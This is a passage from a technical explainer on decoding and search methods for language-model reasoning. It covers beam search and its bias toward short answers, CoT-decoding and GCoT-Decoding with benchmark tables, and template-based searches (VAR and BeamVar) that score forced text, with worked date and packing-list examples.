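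One cause is the preference for short outputs. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017), a tutorial, explains that a larger beam is better at finding the short sentences that the score favours. In an extreme case, a translation model might give a probability of 0.001 to ending the sentence before writing any words. A good translation of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, has a total probability of only 0.0008, so the empty translation is more probable. A beam of five drops the empty translation immediately because many first words are more probable than 0.001. A beam of a thousand may keep it and then return it as the highest-scoring translation. Besides length normalisation, the tutorial mentions the remedy of multiplying the translation's probability by the probability of its length, given the length of the original sentence.

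Another explanation comes from linguistics. People seem to spread information fairly evenly through a sentence, and a token with probability p carries −log p of information, so an improbable token carries a lot. For example, a text of four tokens that each have probability 0.37 has a total probability of 0.0187. A text that opens with a token of probability 0.021 and continues with three tokens at 0.97 has a total of 0.0192, so it is slightly more probable, but its information is spread very unevenly. A narrow beam discards the second text after the first token, while a wide beam may keep it long enough to win. On this account, narrow beams worked well partly because their search errors happened to remove unnatural text.

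Small beams still help general-purpose language models translate. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested beam widths of 4 and 8 with Llama-2-7B in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*. Beam search beat greedy decoding in three of four language directions on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The score rose from 28.8 to 30.1 for German to English but fell from 15.2 to 14.5 for English to Chinese.

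In reasoning, the equivalent of the empty translation is an answer with no reasoning steps. It is short, so a wide beam is likely to keep it and rank it highly. This may partly explain why accuracy on AQuA fell as the beam widened in the 2022 self-consistency experiments.

### Why the hypotheses are near-copies

A beam of eight rarely produces eight distinct attempts at a problem. *Diverse Beam Search* (2016) observes that most completions tend to extend a single high-scoring hypothesis, so the outputs are usually small variations on one text.

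The selection step makes the hypotheses in a beam increasingly alike. Suppose a beam of two holds hypothesis A with probability 0.6 and hypothesis B with probability 0.1. If A's two most probable next tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, those continuations score 0.30 and 0.18. B's continuations cannot score above 0.10, so the beam keeps both of A's and drops B. This repeats as the text grows, until all the surviving hypotheses share a long beginning and differ only in the last few words.

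Differences in wording make the problem worse. A model can often write "so" or "therefore" at the same point with similar probability, and five such choices produce 32 versions of the same solution. All 32 contain the same mistakes, so keeping them all is no better than keeping one.

Diverse beam search divides the K hypotheses into G groups and fills the groups in order at every step. Hypotheses in later groups lose points for resembling those that earlier groups have just chosen:

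score = log p(y₁ … yₜ | x) − λ × (similarity to the hypotheses in earlier groups)

A simple similarity measure counts how many earlier hypotheses chose the same token at that position. With λ = 1, the value Shi and colleagues used, each earlier use of a token divides its effective probability by e, about 2.7. In the arithmetic example with two groups of one, the first group takes "14" (0.45). For the second group, "14" counts as only 0.17, so that group takes "8 +" (0.35). The penalty is too weak for the case of A and B if they differ in their first token, because 0.6 divided by 2.7 is 0.22, still more than 0.1.

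The larger limitation is that the penalty applies to tokens rather than ideas, so a hypothesis can avoid it if it contains a different word followed by the same calculation.

### How beam search does on reasoning tasks

Shi and colleagues made the broadest comparison, running 14 decoding methods on many tasks. On GSM8K, they gave base models eight worked examples and asked instruction-tuned models to reason step by step. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of their models. The beam width is in brackets, followed by the number of groups for diverse beam search.

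| Model | Greedy | Beam search | Diverse beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.9 | 17.2 (8) | 17.7 (4, 2) |
| Llama-2-70B | 57.4 | 59.4 (4) | 58.8 (4, 2) |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 51.9 | 50.9 (4) | 53.9 (8, 2) |
| Mistral-7B | 43.9 | 46.7 (8) | 45.8 (8, 2) |
| Vicuna-7B | 18.0 | 25.5 (8) | 21.7 (8, 2) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 69.6 | 71.0 (8) | 69.8 (4, 2) |
| MPT-7B-Instruct | 4.9 | 2.9 (4) | 4.1 (4, 4) |

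Excluding compressed versions of the same models, beam search beat greedy decoding for 16 of 19 models, with a median gain of 2.7 points. These figures slightly overstate beam search's advantage, because Shi and colleagues reported the better of the two widths for each model and dataset, while greedy decoding has no setting to tune. Ordinary beam search also beat diverse beam search for 13 of the 19, so forcing hypotheses to differ did not generally help. On StrategyQA the gains were smaller, from 60.8% to 62.3% for Llama-2-7B and from 59.9% to 60.4% for its chat version, both at width 4.

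The choice of decoding method mattered less for larger and instruction-tuned models. Shi and colleagues measured the spread of GSM8K scores across methods as the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 23% for Llama-2-7B, 12% for the 70B model and 2% for the 70B chat model. One likely reason is that tuned models concentrate probability on fewer tokens at each step, which leaves a search fewer alternatives to explore. On GSM8K, the average entropy per token was 1.05 for Llama-2-7B and 0.27 for its chat version.

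Beam search did worse than voting. With 20 samples, voting reached 22.1% for Llama-2-7B and 37.8% for its chat version, while the best results without voting were 17.7% and 28.8%. Voting used 20 traces and beam search used a beam of at most 8, so the two methods did not use equal compute. Beam search is slower than greedy decoding, but by a much smaller factor than the beam width. On a single GPU, with questions run one at a time, ordinary and diverse beam search took 1.13 to 1.41 times as long as greedy decoding, and the slowdown grew with the length of the text.

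Beam search did worse than greedy decoding when the prompt had no worked examples or request for reasoning. Wang and Zhou gave the base version of Mistral-7B plain GSM8K questions, and it got 9.9% right with greedy decoding and 6.7% with a beam width of 10. When Shi and colleagues gave a base Mistral-7B eight worked examples, beam search raised its score by 2.8 points.

*GCoT-Decoding* repeated the plain-question test in 2026 with newer models, again at width 10. The table gives the results on GSM8K and on MultiArith.

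| Model | Greedy, GSM8K | Beam, GSM8K | Greedy, MultiArith | Beam, MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.5% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 15.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 11.6% | 10.2% | 18.7% | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% | 17.1% | 38.8% | 38.1% |

Beam search also scored lower than greedy decoding on yes-or-no questions about sport and on three tasks with free-form answers, including reading comprehension with Qwen2.5-14B. It scored lower in all 27 comparisons, though most of the gaps were under two points.

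The prompt is the most likely explanation for the contrast. When it includes worked solutions, nearly all the model's probable continuations contain steps, so a beam compares one worked solution with another. Without those examples, many of the probable continuations are bare answers, which score well on total probability because they have few tokens, and a wide beam finds them.

### Branching once, at the first token

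Wang and Zhou's CoT-decoding avoids this competition between short answers and worked solutions. It takes the model's ten most probable first tokens, decodes greedily from each, and compares the ten finished traces. It keeps all ten until they are finished, so they can't all end up as continuations of the same first token.

To choose among them, Wang and Zhou ignore the probability of the trace and measure how sure the model is of its final answer. For each token of the answer, they subtract the probability of the second most probable token from that of the most probable one, and average the differences:

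Δ = (1/m) × Σ [p(top token) − p(second token)], over the m tokens of the answer

In Wang and Zhou's question about the price of 16 glasses, the wrong answers of $60 had a Δ between 0.029 and 0.058, while the trace that worked through the price and reached $64 had a Δ of 0.994. A vote would have returned $60, the most common answer. They checked 100 GSM8K questions by hand and found that the trace with the highest Δ contained written reasoning 88% of the time. Choosing by Δ got 72% of those questions right, compared with 51% for choosing by length-normalised probability. Choosing by Δ also got 95% of the questions about even or odd birth years right.

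The table shows accuracy on the full GSM8K test set. Every method except greedy decoding used ten traces, and the bottom half shows results with an added instruction to reason step by step.

| Prompt | Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Greedy | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Plain question | Vote over samples | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| Plain question | CoT-decoding | 25.1% | 63.2% |
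| Step by step | Greedy | 17.5% | 75.1% |
| Step by step | Vote over samples | 39.4% | 85.3% |
| Step by step | CoT-decoding | 40.2% | 78.6% |
| Step by step | CoT-decoding, Δ summed by answer | 48.4% | 87.0% |

Most of the benefit comes from getting the model to write out its steps. Once the prompt asks for them, picking the single trace with the highest Δ does worse than a plain vote on PaLM-2 Large. Summing Δ over all traces that reach the same answer does slightly better than the vote. The sum acts as a vote weighted by confidence in the answer rather than by the probability of the trace.

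CoT-decoding is weaker on long problems. Wang and Zhou found that the model could produce a correct trace when the solution took one or two steps but struggled from three steps onwards. On the hardest multistep arithmetic they tried, CoT-decoding raised accuracy from 0% to only 16%. Computing Δ also requires finding the answer in the text. *GCoT-Decoding* reports that asking the model to restate its answer, instead of taking the last number in the trace, often lowered CoT-decoding's accuracy on GSM8K and MultiArith towards that of greedy decoding.

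*GCoT-Decoding* changes both the branching and the selection. In its analysis of 100 GSM8K questions on which the top-ranked first token led to a wrong answer, the second-ranked token led to a right answer on only 8, the third-ranked on 2 and the tenth-ranked on 44. *GCoT-Decoding* therefore starts from ten tokens spread along the ranking at the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on. Where a token's probability drops to a low point below 0.2, the method steps back one token, tries two alternatives and decodes greedily again. Finally, it groups answers with similar meanings and picks the group with the highest total confidence.

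The new method helps most when answers have no fixed format. With Gemma-7B on reading comprehension, its responses contained the correct answer 54.6% of the time, compared with 42.8% for greedy decoding and 25.7% for a version of CoT-decoding adapted to free-form answers. On GSM8K, it scored higher than CoT-decoding with Llama-3.1-8B (41.7% to 36.3%) but lower with Mistral-7B (18.0% to 21.9%) and Gemma-7B (21.8% to 25.4%).

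### Whether to explore where the model is unsure

*GCoT-Decoding* branches at points where the model's confidence is low. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (Li, Su et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) argues for nearly the opposite. Low confidence can mean that several continuations are valid, in which case exploring makes sense. It can also mean that the model can't predict the next token well, and then the alternatives are mostly wrong too.

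To find out which is more common, they fed reference solutions to the model and recorded how it ranked each token that came next. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, when the top token had a probability above 0.8, it was correct 90.7% of the time and the second-ranked token was correct 3.9% of the time. At low confidence, every rank was unreliable. This test somewhat overstates the error rate, because it counts a valid rewording of the solution as a mistake.

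In another experiment, which does not depend on matching the reference, Li and colleagues decoded greedily except where the model's confidence fell within a chosen range. They sampled at those positions and took a majority vote over the answers. Sampling where the model was least confident did not improve accuracy and added few new answers. The largest gains came from sampling where the top token had a probability between 0.3 and 0.6.

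They then tried a rule that switches to greedy decoding whenever the top token's probability is below 0.3. With 32 votes on GSM8K, it raised accuracy from 38.6% to 40.6% for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and from 73.1% to 75.5% for one with 1.5 billion. At 3 billion parameters, accuracy barely changed (81.1% to 81.0%). For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on the 2024 AIME questions, the share of correct individual traces rose from 48.7% to 55.2%, but accuracy with 32 votes stayed at 92.6%.

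These experiments used random sampling, so they don't directly show that a beam should ignore uncertain tokens. A beam search takes the highest-ranked alternatives and can drop them later, while a sampled trace keeps every token it draws. Still, the results suggest that alternatives at the least certain positions are often not worth a place in the beam.

They are also compatible with CoT-decoding, which departs from the top-ranked token only at the first token and then decodes greedily. That first token often settles whether the model writes out its steps. When *GCoT-Decoding* replaced its branching at the first token with random sampling at every token and kept the rest of the method the same, Gemma-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 21.8% to between 7.9% and 9.4%. The method also steps back at low points, tries two alternatives, continues each greedily and weighs the results by confidence.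 This added only one percentage point on the same test.

### Sudoku, where probability tracks correctness

Beam search helped much more in a study of Sudoku. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with 42 million parameters on 1.8 million solved puzzles. The model writes a solution cell by cell, with one token each for the row, column and digit. The training data lists the cells in the order in which a conventional solver program could work them out, easiest first.

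| Beam width | Correct cells | Fully correct puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 94.23% | 87.18% |
| 3 | 96.07% | 91.36% |
| 5 | 98.03% | 94.21% |

A beam of five removed more than half of the failures. Most of the model's mistakes came from its choice of which cell to fill next. When the solver told it which cell was easiest at each point, the model wrote the right digit 99.02% of the time. Shah and colleagues suggest that the model hesitates between several cells, and that if it can explore more than one, it will be more confident in its predictions along the true solution than along the wrong ones. On a separate set of 18,000 puzzles, greedy decoding solved 94.76%, and a beam of five raised this only to 95.43%.

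Several features of Sudoku make total probability a good score. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, so a wrong digit eventually leaves a cell that no digit fits, and the model then has no valid continuation to give high probability. The model learned only from correct solutions, so it did not learn to imitate common human mistakes. Every complete solution to a given puzzle has the same number of tokens, so the score does not favor short outputs. A word problem lacks these protections, so a solution with a wrong first step can continue fluently, and with high probability, to a wrong answer.

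## Searching over the variables of a reasoning template

Sudoku suits beam search partly because every solution has the same parts in the same form. A template gives a word problem some of that regularity. It is a text with blanks for the intermediate results and the answer, and the model fills in only the blanks. A search can then compare whole values, such as two candidate dates, rather than texts with the same number of tokens.

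### Writing the reasoning as a template

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who call a template a sketch, write it as an alternation of forced text p and variables v:

p₁ [v₂] p₃ [v₄] p₅ …

In a reasoning template, a variable is a blank that the model fills in, and forced text is a fixed part that the program inserts regardless of what the model would have written there. Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting is a small template in which the question and the instruction to think step by step are forced text and the reasoning is one long variable.

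For arithmetic, dates and question answering, they used a template that collects short thoughts and then asks for a conclusion. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```
(question and answer options)
Let's think step by step.
- [THOUGHT]              (repeated, up to 12 times)
Overall this means, [CONCLUSION]
Therefore, the answer is [ANSWER]
```

The program adds thought lines until a thought contains a word such as "answer" or it reaches a limit of 5 to 12 lines, depending on the task.

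Their other template feeds the problem to the model one sentence at a time and asks for the current state after each sentence. They used it for problems in which something changes repeatedly, such as who holds which object after a series of swaps. With an invented problem filled in, it looks like this:

```
Let's digest this step by step.
Ann has the red ball and Ben has the blue one.
So now, [STATE]
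Ann and Ben swap.
So now, [STATE]
Overall this means [ANSWER]
```

Each variable has one or more stopping phrases, typically a full stop or a line break, that mark the end of its value. When one appears, the program closes the blank and moves on. If the model generates an end-of-text token inside a blank, the program closes only that blank and continues with the rest of the template.

A template can restrict the values of a variable, for instance to the letters A to F or to whole numbers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do this with LMQL, a query language for language models that Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2022), in *Prompting Is Programming*, had introduced earlier. Before every token, LMQL works out which tokens could still lead to an allowed value. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to one:

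p′(t) = m(t) × p(t) / Σᵤ m(u) × p(u), where m(t) is 1 for an allowed token and 0 otherwise

Restricting the model's output makes it usable by other software. When the researchers asked OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to call a calendar, email or weather program, 38 of 100 freely written calls were valid, compared with all 100 when a template fixed the format.

Forced text can also depend on earlier values. In one test, the model had to find its way out of a maze of rooms. The program read the room number the model chose and inserted a description of that room before asking for the next move. A calculator could supply forced text in the same way.

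### Filling the blanks in order, or scoring the whole template

The simplest way to use a template is to give the model the text up to the first blank, let it write until it produces a stopping phrase, append the next piece of forced text, and repeat for each remaining blank. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this stop-and-go inference. The model fills each blank without access to the forced text that comes later, and the program never goes back to change a value.

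The paper illustrates the problem with a list of four fun things to bring on a trip, where the template fixes the second item as "Frisbee". Stop-and-go inference also filled the first blank with "Frisbee", so the list repeated itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "Frisbee" a probability of 0.3 as the first item and "Camera" 0.2. Greedy decoding takes "Frisbee" before the program inserts the second "Frisbee", to which the model gives a very low probability.

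Alternatively, the search can treat the filled-in template as one sequence and multiply the probabilities of all its tokens, forced or not. If the forced "Frisbee" has a probability of 0.001 after a first "Frisbee" and 0.01 after "Camera", the two beginnings score 0.0003 and 0.002, so "Camera" ranks higher. The forced text must keep the model's original probability. If the program masked out every other token and rescaled, the forced token would have probability 1 in every hypothesis and would not affect the ranking.

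Scoring the whole template doesn't change the output if the program decodes greedily, because greedy decoding chooses "Frisbee" before the forced text lowers its score. The search has to keep "Camera" as a candidate until the forced text has been scored.

### The date example with a forced line

In the question about ten days ago, the model first writes today's date and then the date ten days earlier. The question includes the date a week ago, so a template can repeat it between the two blanks as the forced line "One week earlier was 1 September 2021". This line doesn't reveal the answer. Suppose the model gives it a probability of 0.02 after the wrong date for today and 0.6 after the right one. These probabilities are invented, like the others in the example.

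| Today's date | Forced line | Ten days ago | Whole template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September (wrong), 0.55 | 0.02 | 22 August, 0.5 | 0.0055 |
| 8 September (right), 0.45 | 0.6 | 29 August, 0.9 | 0.243 |

Without the forced line, the correct trace led by 0.405 to 0.275. With it, the correct trace leads by a factor of 44. The forced line comes after the first variable but still corrects that variable's value, because "today is 1 September" contradicts "one week earlier was 1 September".

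The forced line also handles the case where keeping two hypotheses didn't help, in which the model gives its second date a probability of 0.9 after either first date. The wrong trace now scores 0.0099, so the search no longer selects it.

The calculation conditions on the forced line. That line has a total probability of 0.55 × 0.02 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.281, so the probability that today is 8 September given that line is 0.27 / 0.281, or about 0.96, up from 0.45. The divisor is the same for every way of filling the blanks, so the highest-scoring template contains the most probable combination of values given the forced text.

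This depends on the contradiction lowering the probabilities the model assigns. Language models often repeat text they have just written, and a weak model might give a second "1 September 2021" a high probability. In the example, the wrong trace would win only if the forced line had a probability above 0.88 after the wrong date. If the second date has probability 0.9 in both traces, a probability above 0.49 for the forced line is enough.

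Sometimes a better template makes the search unnecessary. If the line about the previous week comes before the first blank instead of after it, the model can use that fact when it writes today's date, and greedy decoding may well get the date right. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 solved nearly all of a set of small number puzzles greedily once they reordered the template. Search is most useful when nobody can reorder the text, for instance because the forced text is a reply from another program that depends on the model's earlier choice.

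### VAR: sampling whole values

VAR, short for variable-level beam search, applies beam search to values instead of tokens. With width n, it goes through the template as follows.

1. Start with one empty hypothesis.
2. Take the next variable in the template.
3. Append any forced text that comes before this variable to every hypothesis, all at once.
4. For each hypothesis, sample n values for the variable. Each sample runs until a stopping phrase.
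5. Pool the results. With n hypotheses and n values each, there are n² combinations.
6. Keep the n combinations with the highest score and drop the rest.
7. Set aside the hypotheses that have reached the end of the template, and return to step 2 for the others.

The first round has only one hypothesis, so the search draws n values for the first variable and keeps them all. Selection starts with the second variable. The score is the log-probability of the whole text so far, including forced text, divided by the token count to the power 0.7, the weaker kind of length normalisation. The main benchmark tests used n = 2.

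The printed pseudocode for VAR creates the pool of combinations once, before the loop, and never empties it, so short hypotheses from the previous round would compete with their own extensions. An implementation needs to empty the pool before each variable, since the description in the text clearly has n² fresh combinations every time.

In the date example at width 2, suppose the first round draws both dates. The program appends the forced line to each and samples two answers per date. When the drawn date is 1 September, ten dates besides 22 August again have a probability of 0.05 each.

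| Today's date | Sampled answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | 22 August | 0.0055 |
| 1 September | 25 August | 0.00055 |
| 8 September | 29 August | 0.243 |
| 8 September | 29 August | 0.243 |

The search keeps the two best combinations, which are identical, and returns 29 August.

#### When the samples coincide

The first round will often draw the same date twice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe step 4 as sampling n different continuations, but they give no rule for replacing duplicates. If the two samples are independent, both are 1 September with probability 0.55² = 0.3025 and both are 8 September with probability 0.45² = 0.2025, so they match about half the time (0.505). In the 30% of runs where both are 1 September, the right date never enters the search, and later scoring cannot recover it.

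VAR at width 2 returns the right answer in about 69% of runs on this example, compared with 40.5% for one random trace. A token-level beam search that treats each date as one token always keeps both dates. Lowering the temperature makes duplicate samples more common, and at 0.1 both samples are the wrong date about 78% of the time.

A wider search helps, since five samples all miss the right date only 5% of the time, but it must then draw 25 values for every later variable. Discarding duplicates and drawing again takes less computation. When a variable has a short list of allowed values, such as six answer options, the program can score every value instead of sampling. LMQL has a command for this, but it works only on the last variable of a template.

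Longer values rarely come out word for word the same, though two sampled sentences can still make the same point.

#### The order of scoring and selection

VAR appends forced text at the start of a round and selects at the end, so it always selects before scoring the forced text right after the variable. This does no harm in the date example, because the first round drops nothing. If today's date were the second variable, the search would cut four combinations to two before scoring the line about the previous week, and it might drop 8 September.

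A program can avoid this by appending the next forced text to all n² combinations before selecting. The model then processes that text for n² hypotheses instead of n, which adds little computation if the text is short.

### BeamVar: token-level search with a separate pool for each variable

The second method, BeamVar, extends hypotheses by single tokens, as ordinary beam search does. Ordinary beam search handles templates badly because of the forced text. In the packing list, the hypothesis that starts with "Camera" finishes its first item early, and the forced "Frisbee" then lowers its score from 0.2 to 0.002. Other hypotheses are still in the middle of a longer first item, such as "Snorkelling" at 0.05 and "Insect" at 0.03. A beam of two keeps those and drops the "Camera" hypothesis, even though it has made the most progress. This favours hypotheses that delay the forced text, for instance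 by adding unnecessary text to the first blank.

#### Where the method comes from

Translation researchers had met the same difficulty when they wanted to force particular words into a translation, such as a company's preferred term for a product. Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, grouped hypotheses into separate beams by how many of the required tokens they contained, with one row of a grid for each count. A hypothesis stays in its row when it adds an unconstrained token from the model, and moves up a row when it starts or continues a required phrase. Only hypotheses in the top row, which contain all the required tokens, may finish.

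This worked well for translation. In a simulated editing session where a user supplied up to three missing words per round, the English–German BLEU score rose from 18.44 to 43.92 after three rounds. But with beam width k and C required tokens, the search tracks k × (C + 1) hypotheses. This number grows with the number of constraints and varies between sentences, which makes it awkward to process many sentences together.

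Post and Vilar (2018), in *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation*, kept the total at k and divided it among the groups, called banks. Each bank gets an equal share of the slots, rounded down, and the bank whose candidates meet the most constraints gets the remainder. If a bank has more slots than candidates, the spare slots go first to its neighbours and then to banks further away. With a beam of ten, this method took about 0.6 seconds per sentence regardless of the number of constraints, roughly three times as long as unconstrained translation.

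#### The algorithm

BeamVar applies this scheme to templates and groups hypotheses by the variable they are filling. With width n, it repeats these steps for each token up to a maximum length.

1. If a hypothesis has just finished a variable, append the forced text that follows it, all at once.
2. Extend every hypothesis with its n most probable next tokens.
3. Sort the candidates into pools, one for each variable that some candidate is filling.
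4. Divide the n slots among the pools. Each pool gets an equal share, rounded down, and the pool furthest along in the template gets the remainder. Slots that a pool cannot fill go to pools further along.
5. In each pool, keep the highest-scoring candidates, as many as the pool has slots.
6. Set aside the hypotheses that have completed the template.

Suppose the width is 7 and there are candidates filling variables 1, 2 and 3. Each variable's pool gets two slots, and the pool for variable 3 gets the seventh. If only one candidate is filling variable 2, its spare slot also goes to variable 3, so the split is 2, 1 and 4. In the packing list with a width of 2, the hypothesis that has moved past "Frisbee" gets one slot, and the two hypotheses still filling the first item compete for the other.

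When the beam is narrow, the rule strongly favours hypotheses that are further along. With two slots and candidates in three pools, each pool's equal share rounds down to zero, and both slots go to the furthest pool if it has two candidates. A hypothesis with a long, careful thought can then lose its place to one with a short thought, whatever their scores.

In the date example, if each date counts as one token, BeamVar at width 2 keeps both dates, adds the forced line and always ends up with 29 August. Real values take several tokens, and the beam inside a pool tends to produce near-copies, as any token-level beam does, so two slots could go to "8 September" and "8th September". VAR draws each value independently, so it is less likely to fill its slots with small variations on one sentence, but it may draw the same short value twice.

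#### Text still to come

*Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (Papay and Klinger, 2026) showed that grid beam search tends to satisfy the easy constraints first, a bias that is also relevant to BeamVar. Hypotheses that have met the same number of constraints compete with each other, even if one has already placed a rare word and the other only common ones. The one with the rare word has a lower score so far and usually loses, although its remaining constraints are easier.

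They measured this by having a small model, TinyLlama-1.1B, write 1,000 one-sentence stories, each containing five randomly chosen words. Common words tended to come earlier than rare ones (rank correlation of −0.100 between a word's frequency and its position). An older method that keeps a separate beam for every subset of constraints showed no significant bias and found more probable sentences, but it took 46.6 seconds per sentence instead of 21.2, and the number of beams can double with each added constraint.

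Their correction subtracts an estimate of the cost of the constraints that a hypothesis has yet to meet:

score(h) = ln p(h) − C(h)

C(h) is the smallest total penalty for completing the remaining constraints, where a token's penalty is larger the rarer it is on average in the model's output. On the random-word stories, this removed the significant bias and gave slightly more probable sentences at about the same speed.

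A template fixes the order of its forced text, so hypotheses in the same BeamVar pool always have the same forced text ahead of them. The bias towards easy constraints therefore cannot arise in this form, and Papay and Klinger's correction would have no effect, since it would subtract the same amount from every hypothesis in the pool. But BeamVar still compares hypotheses without considering how well the coming text fits each of them. When 1 September and 8 September compete in one pool, 1 September leads by 0.55 to 0.45, even though the next line will cut its score to a fiftieth. If the pool has one slot, BeamVar drops 8 September, the right date. As with VAR, scoring the next forced text before selecting would solve this, and it gives an exact figure where Papay and Klinger had to use an average.

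### What can go wrong

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that templates work only if they are not too restrictive, and their printed examples show that a sensible-looking template can easily damage the reasoning. On the question about ten days ago, they made each thought stop at a full stop. The date appears in the question as "Sept. 1st, 2021", and the model's first thought ended at "Sept." The next thoughts were "1st", "2021", "a week ago" and "10 days ago". The conclusion also stopped at "Sept.", and the answer was wrong. Decimal numbers would cause the same problem. A line break is a safer stopping phrase for reasoning that contains dates, abbreviations or amounts of money.

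Loops also cause problems. On the question about how much money four girls had raised, the model had a total by the fifth numbered step. The program was supposed to stop generating steps once one contained "answer", but the model wrote "Answer" and the check was case-sensitive. The loop therefore ran for all ten steps, and the model filled one of the extra steps with nonsensical algebra. A search over such a template wastes computation on unnecessary steps.

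Forced text can also distort the score if the model assigns its wording a low probability. In the date example, suppose the model writes the correct date as 09/08/2021. It may then give "One week earlier was 1 September 2021" a probability of only 0.01 because the date format has changed. The right trace scores 0.45 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.00405, which is less than the wrong trace's 0.0055. Restricting the first variable to one date format avoids this.

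Stock phrases such as "However, on the other hand" carry the same risk, because their style makes them more probable after some thoughts than after others, and this difference affects the score. A template's author can check for this by printing the probability of each piece of forced text for a few questions with known answers. If the probability is about equally low after right and wrong values, the text adds only noise, and the author can reword it or leave it out of the score. Forced text is most useful when it states a fact that a wrong value would contradict.

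### What access to the model the search needs

To fill a template greedily, a program only needs the model to continue a text that the program has partly written and to stop at a given phrase. VAR also needs the log-probability of every sampled and forced token, and BeamVar needs the most probable next tokens at each step as well. The log-probabilities of forced tokens are the hardest of these to get from a commercial service, because many interfaces report probabilities only for text the model generated. A program can leave forced tokens out of the score and still run the search, but then the forced line in the date example no longer lowers the score of the wrong date.

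Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' experiments on OpenAI models depended on the company's Completions API, which continues a given text. They note that OpenAI has since restricted this API, so nobody can repeat their tests of VAR and BeamVar on OpenAI models. Anyone can still repeat their Llama-2 tests, since that model can be run locally. OpenAI also labelled the Completions API "legacy", said it had no plans to publicly release new models for it, and withdrew text-davinci-003 on 4 January 2024.

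Little of it is left. OpenAI's *Completions* reference lists three models, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for all three. By OpenAI's definition, a model no longer accepts requests through the standard API after shutdown.

Open models that run on one's own hardware are therefore the practical choice. The Transformers library gives a program the model's full distribution over next tokens, which is all either method requires, and LMQL builds on this library. The researchers' own decoding library, dclib, contains both VAR and BeamVar. According to the first version of the paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, dclib also works with llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers.

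Serving software such as vLLM imitates OpenAI's interface and can return the prompt along with the model's output, but this function can break. The natural way to score forced text is to have the server return the prompt without generating new text. matheper (2024), in *Echo without asking for new tokens or logprobs in OpenAI Completions API*, reported that a recent change had stopped vLLM from doing this. A useful test before building a search on a server is to send it a sentence and check that it returns log-probabilities for every token.

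### Related ways of searching over intermediate values

LMQL itself can search over templates with scripted beam search, which keeps n hypotheses across all the blanks of a program. Each hypothesis runs its own copy of the program, so different values can lead to different later text. In the motivating example, a program prompts the model to name an expert on the circumference of the Earth and then to answer as that expert would. If the program fixes the name first, it cannot take the answer into account when choosing the name. Scripted beam search can consider both together, but it keeps the best n hypotheses overall at every step, while BeamVar keeps separate pools.

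*Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general account. It treats a chain of model calls as a probabilistic program, which is a program with random variables, some of whose values can be fixed as observed. Here the variables are strings, such as a thought or an answer, and the language model supplies their probabilities. Chain-of-thought prompting is a program with a question, a thought and an answer, and a separate judge adds a variable for whether the thought is valid. The program can then be used to find the most probable answer given that the judge accepts the thought. Forced text is also an observation, and the rise from 0.45 to 0.96 in the date example is the kind of inference they mean. They did not make this inference efficient, and tried only drawing samples and discarding those that didn't match the observations.

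*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) addresses that problem. Programs in its library, LLaMPPL, can sample text, observe text or require a condition to hold. Sequential Monte Carlo, which Power-SMC also uses, resembles VAR but chooses survivors at random in proportion to their weights. The library stores the model's internal results for beginnings that several hypotheses share, so it computes them only once. VAR's hypotheses also share long beginnings, so storing these results would save it a good deal of computation.

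#### Changing a value without running the model again

Changing a value in an ordinary trace usually means regenerating everything after it. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (Garg, Israel et al., 2026) avoids this for solutions that the model writes as programs. The method saves the token probabilities from one generated program, turns its digits and operators into variables, and samples new values from the saved probabilities. For example, if the model was asked to add the smallest positive even number to the smallest prime and wrote `return 0 + 2`, the method can replace the 0 with a 2 without running the model again. A verifier then picks among the resulting programs. On three benchmarks, including GSM8K, this raised accuracy by up to 7% without the model generating any more text.

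The method assumes that later tokens do not depend on the ones it changes. This would fail badly for a date written in prose, where replacing 1 September with 8 September and leaving the rest alone gives a trace that still ends on 22 August. In a program, the computer recalculates the result, so much of what depends on the changed value updates automatically. However, the assumption means that the method cannot use later text as evidence about earlier values, as VAR does with forced text. The method is also limited to values that fit in one token, because computing the probabilities of longer ones is intractable in general.

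#### Choosing a consistent set of statements

VAR and BeamVar fix values in the order they appear in the template. Maieutic prompting chooses all the values together, but only for statements that are true or false. In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) start from a statement such as "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars" and ask the model to complete both "True, because" and "False, because". Each explanation is a new statement, so they can ask for reasons for and against it too. Repeating this builds a tree, which in their tests was two levels deep and had at most 18 explanations.

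They keep only branches that end in a statement on which the model is consistent, which means that it calls the statement true and its negation false, or the reverse. This check removes a surprising amount of noise, since GPT-3 answered "true" both to the claim that one comes before zero and to the claim that one comes after it. The strength of the model's belief in a statement E is

w(E) = [p(True | E) − p(True | not E)] / [p(True | E) + p(True | not E)]

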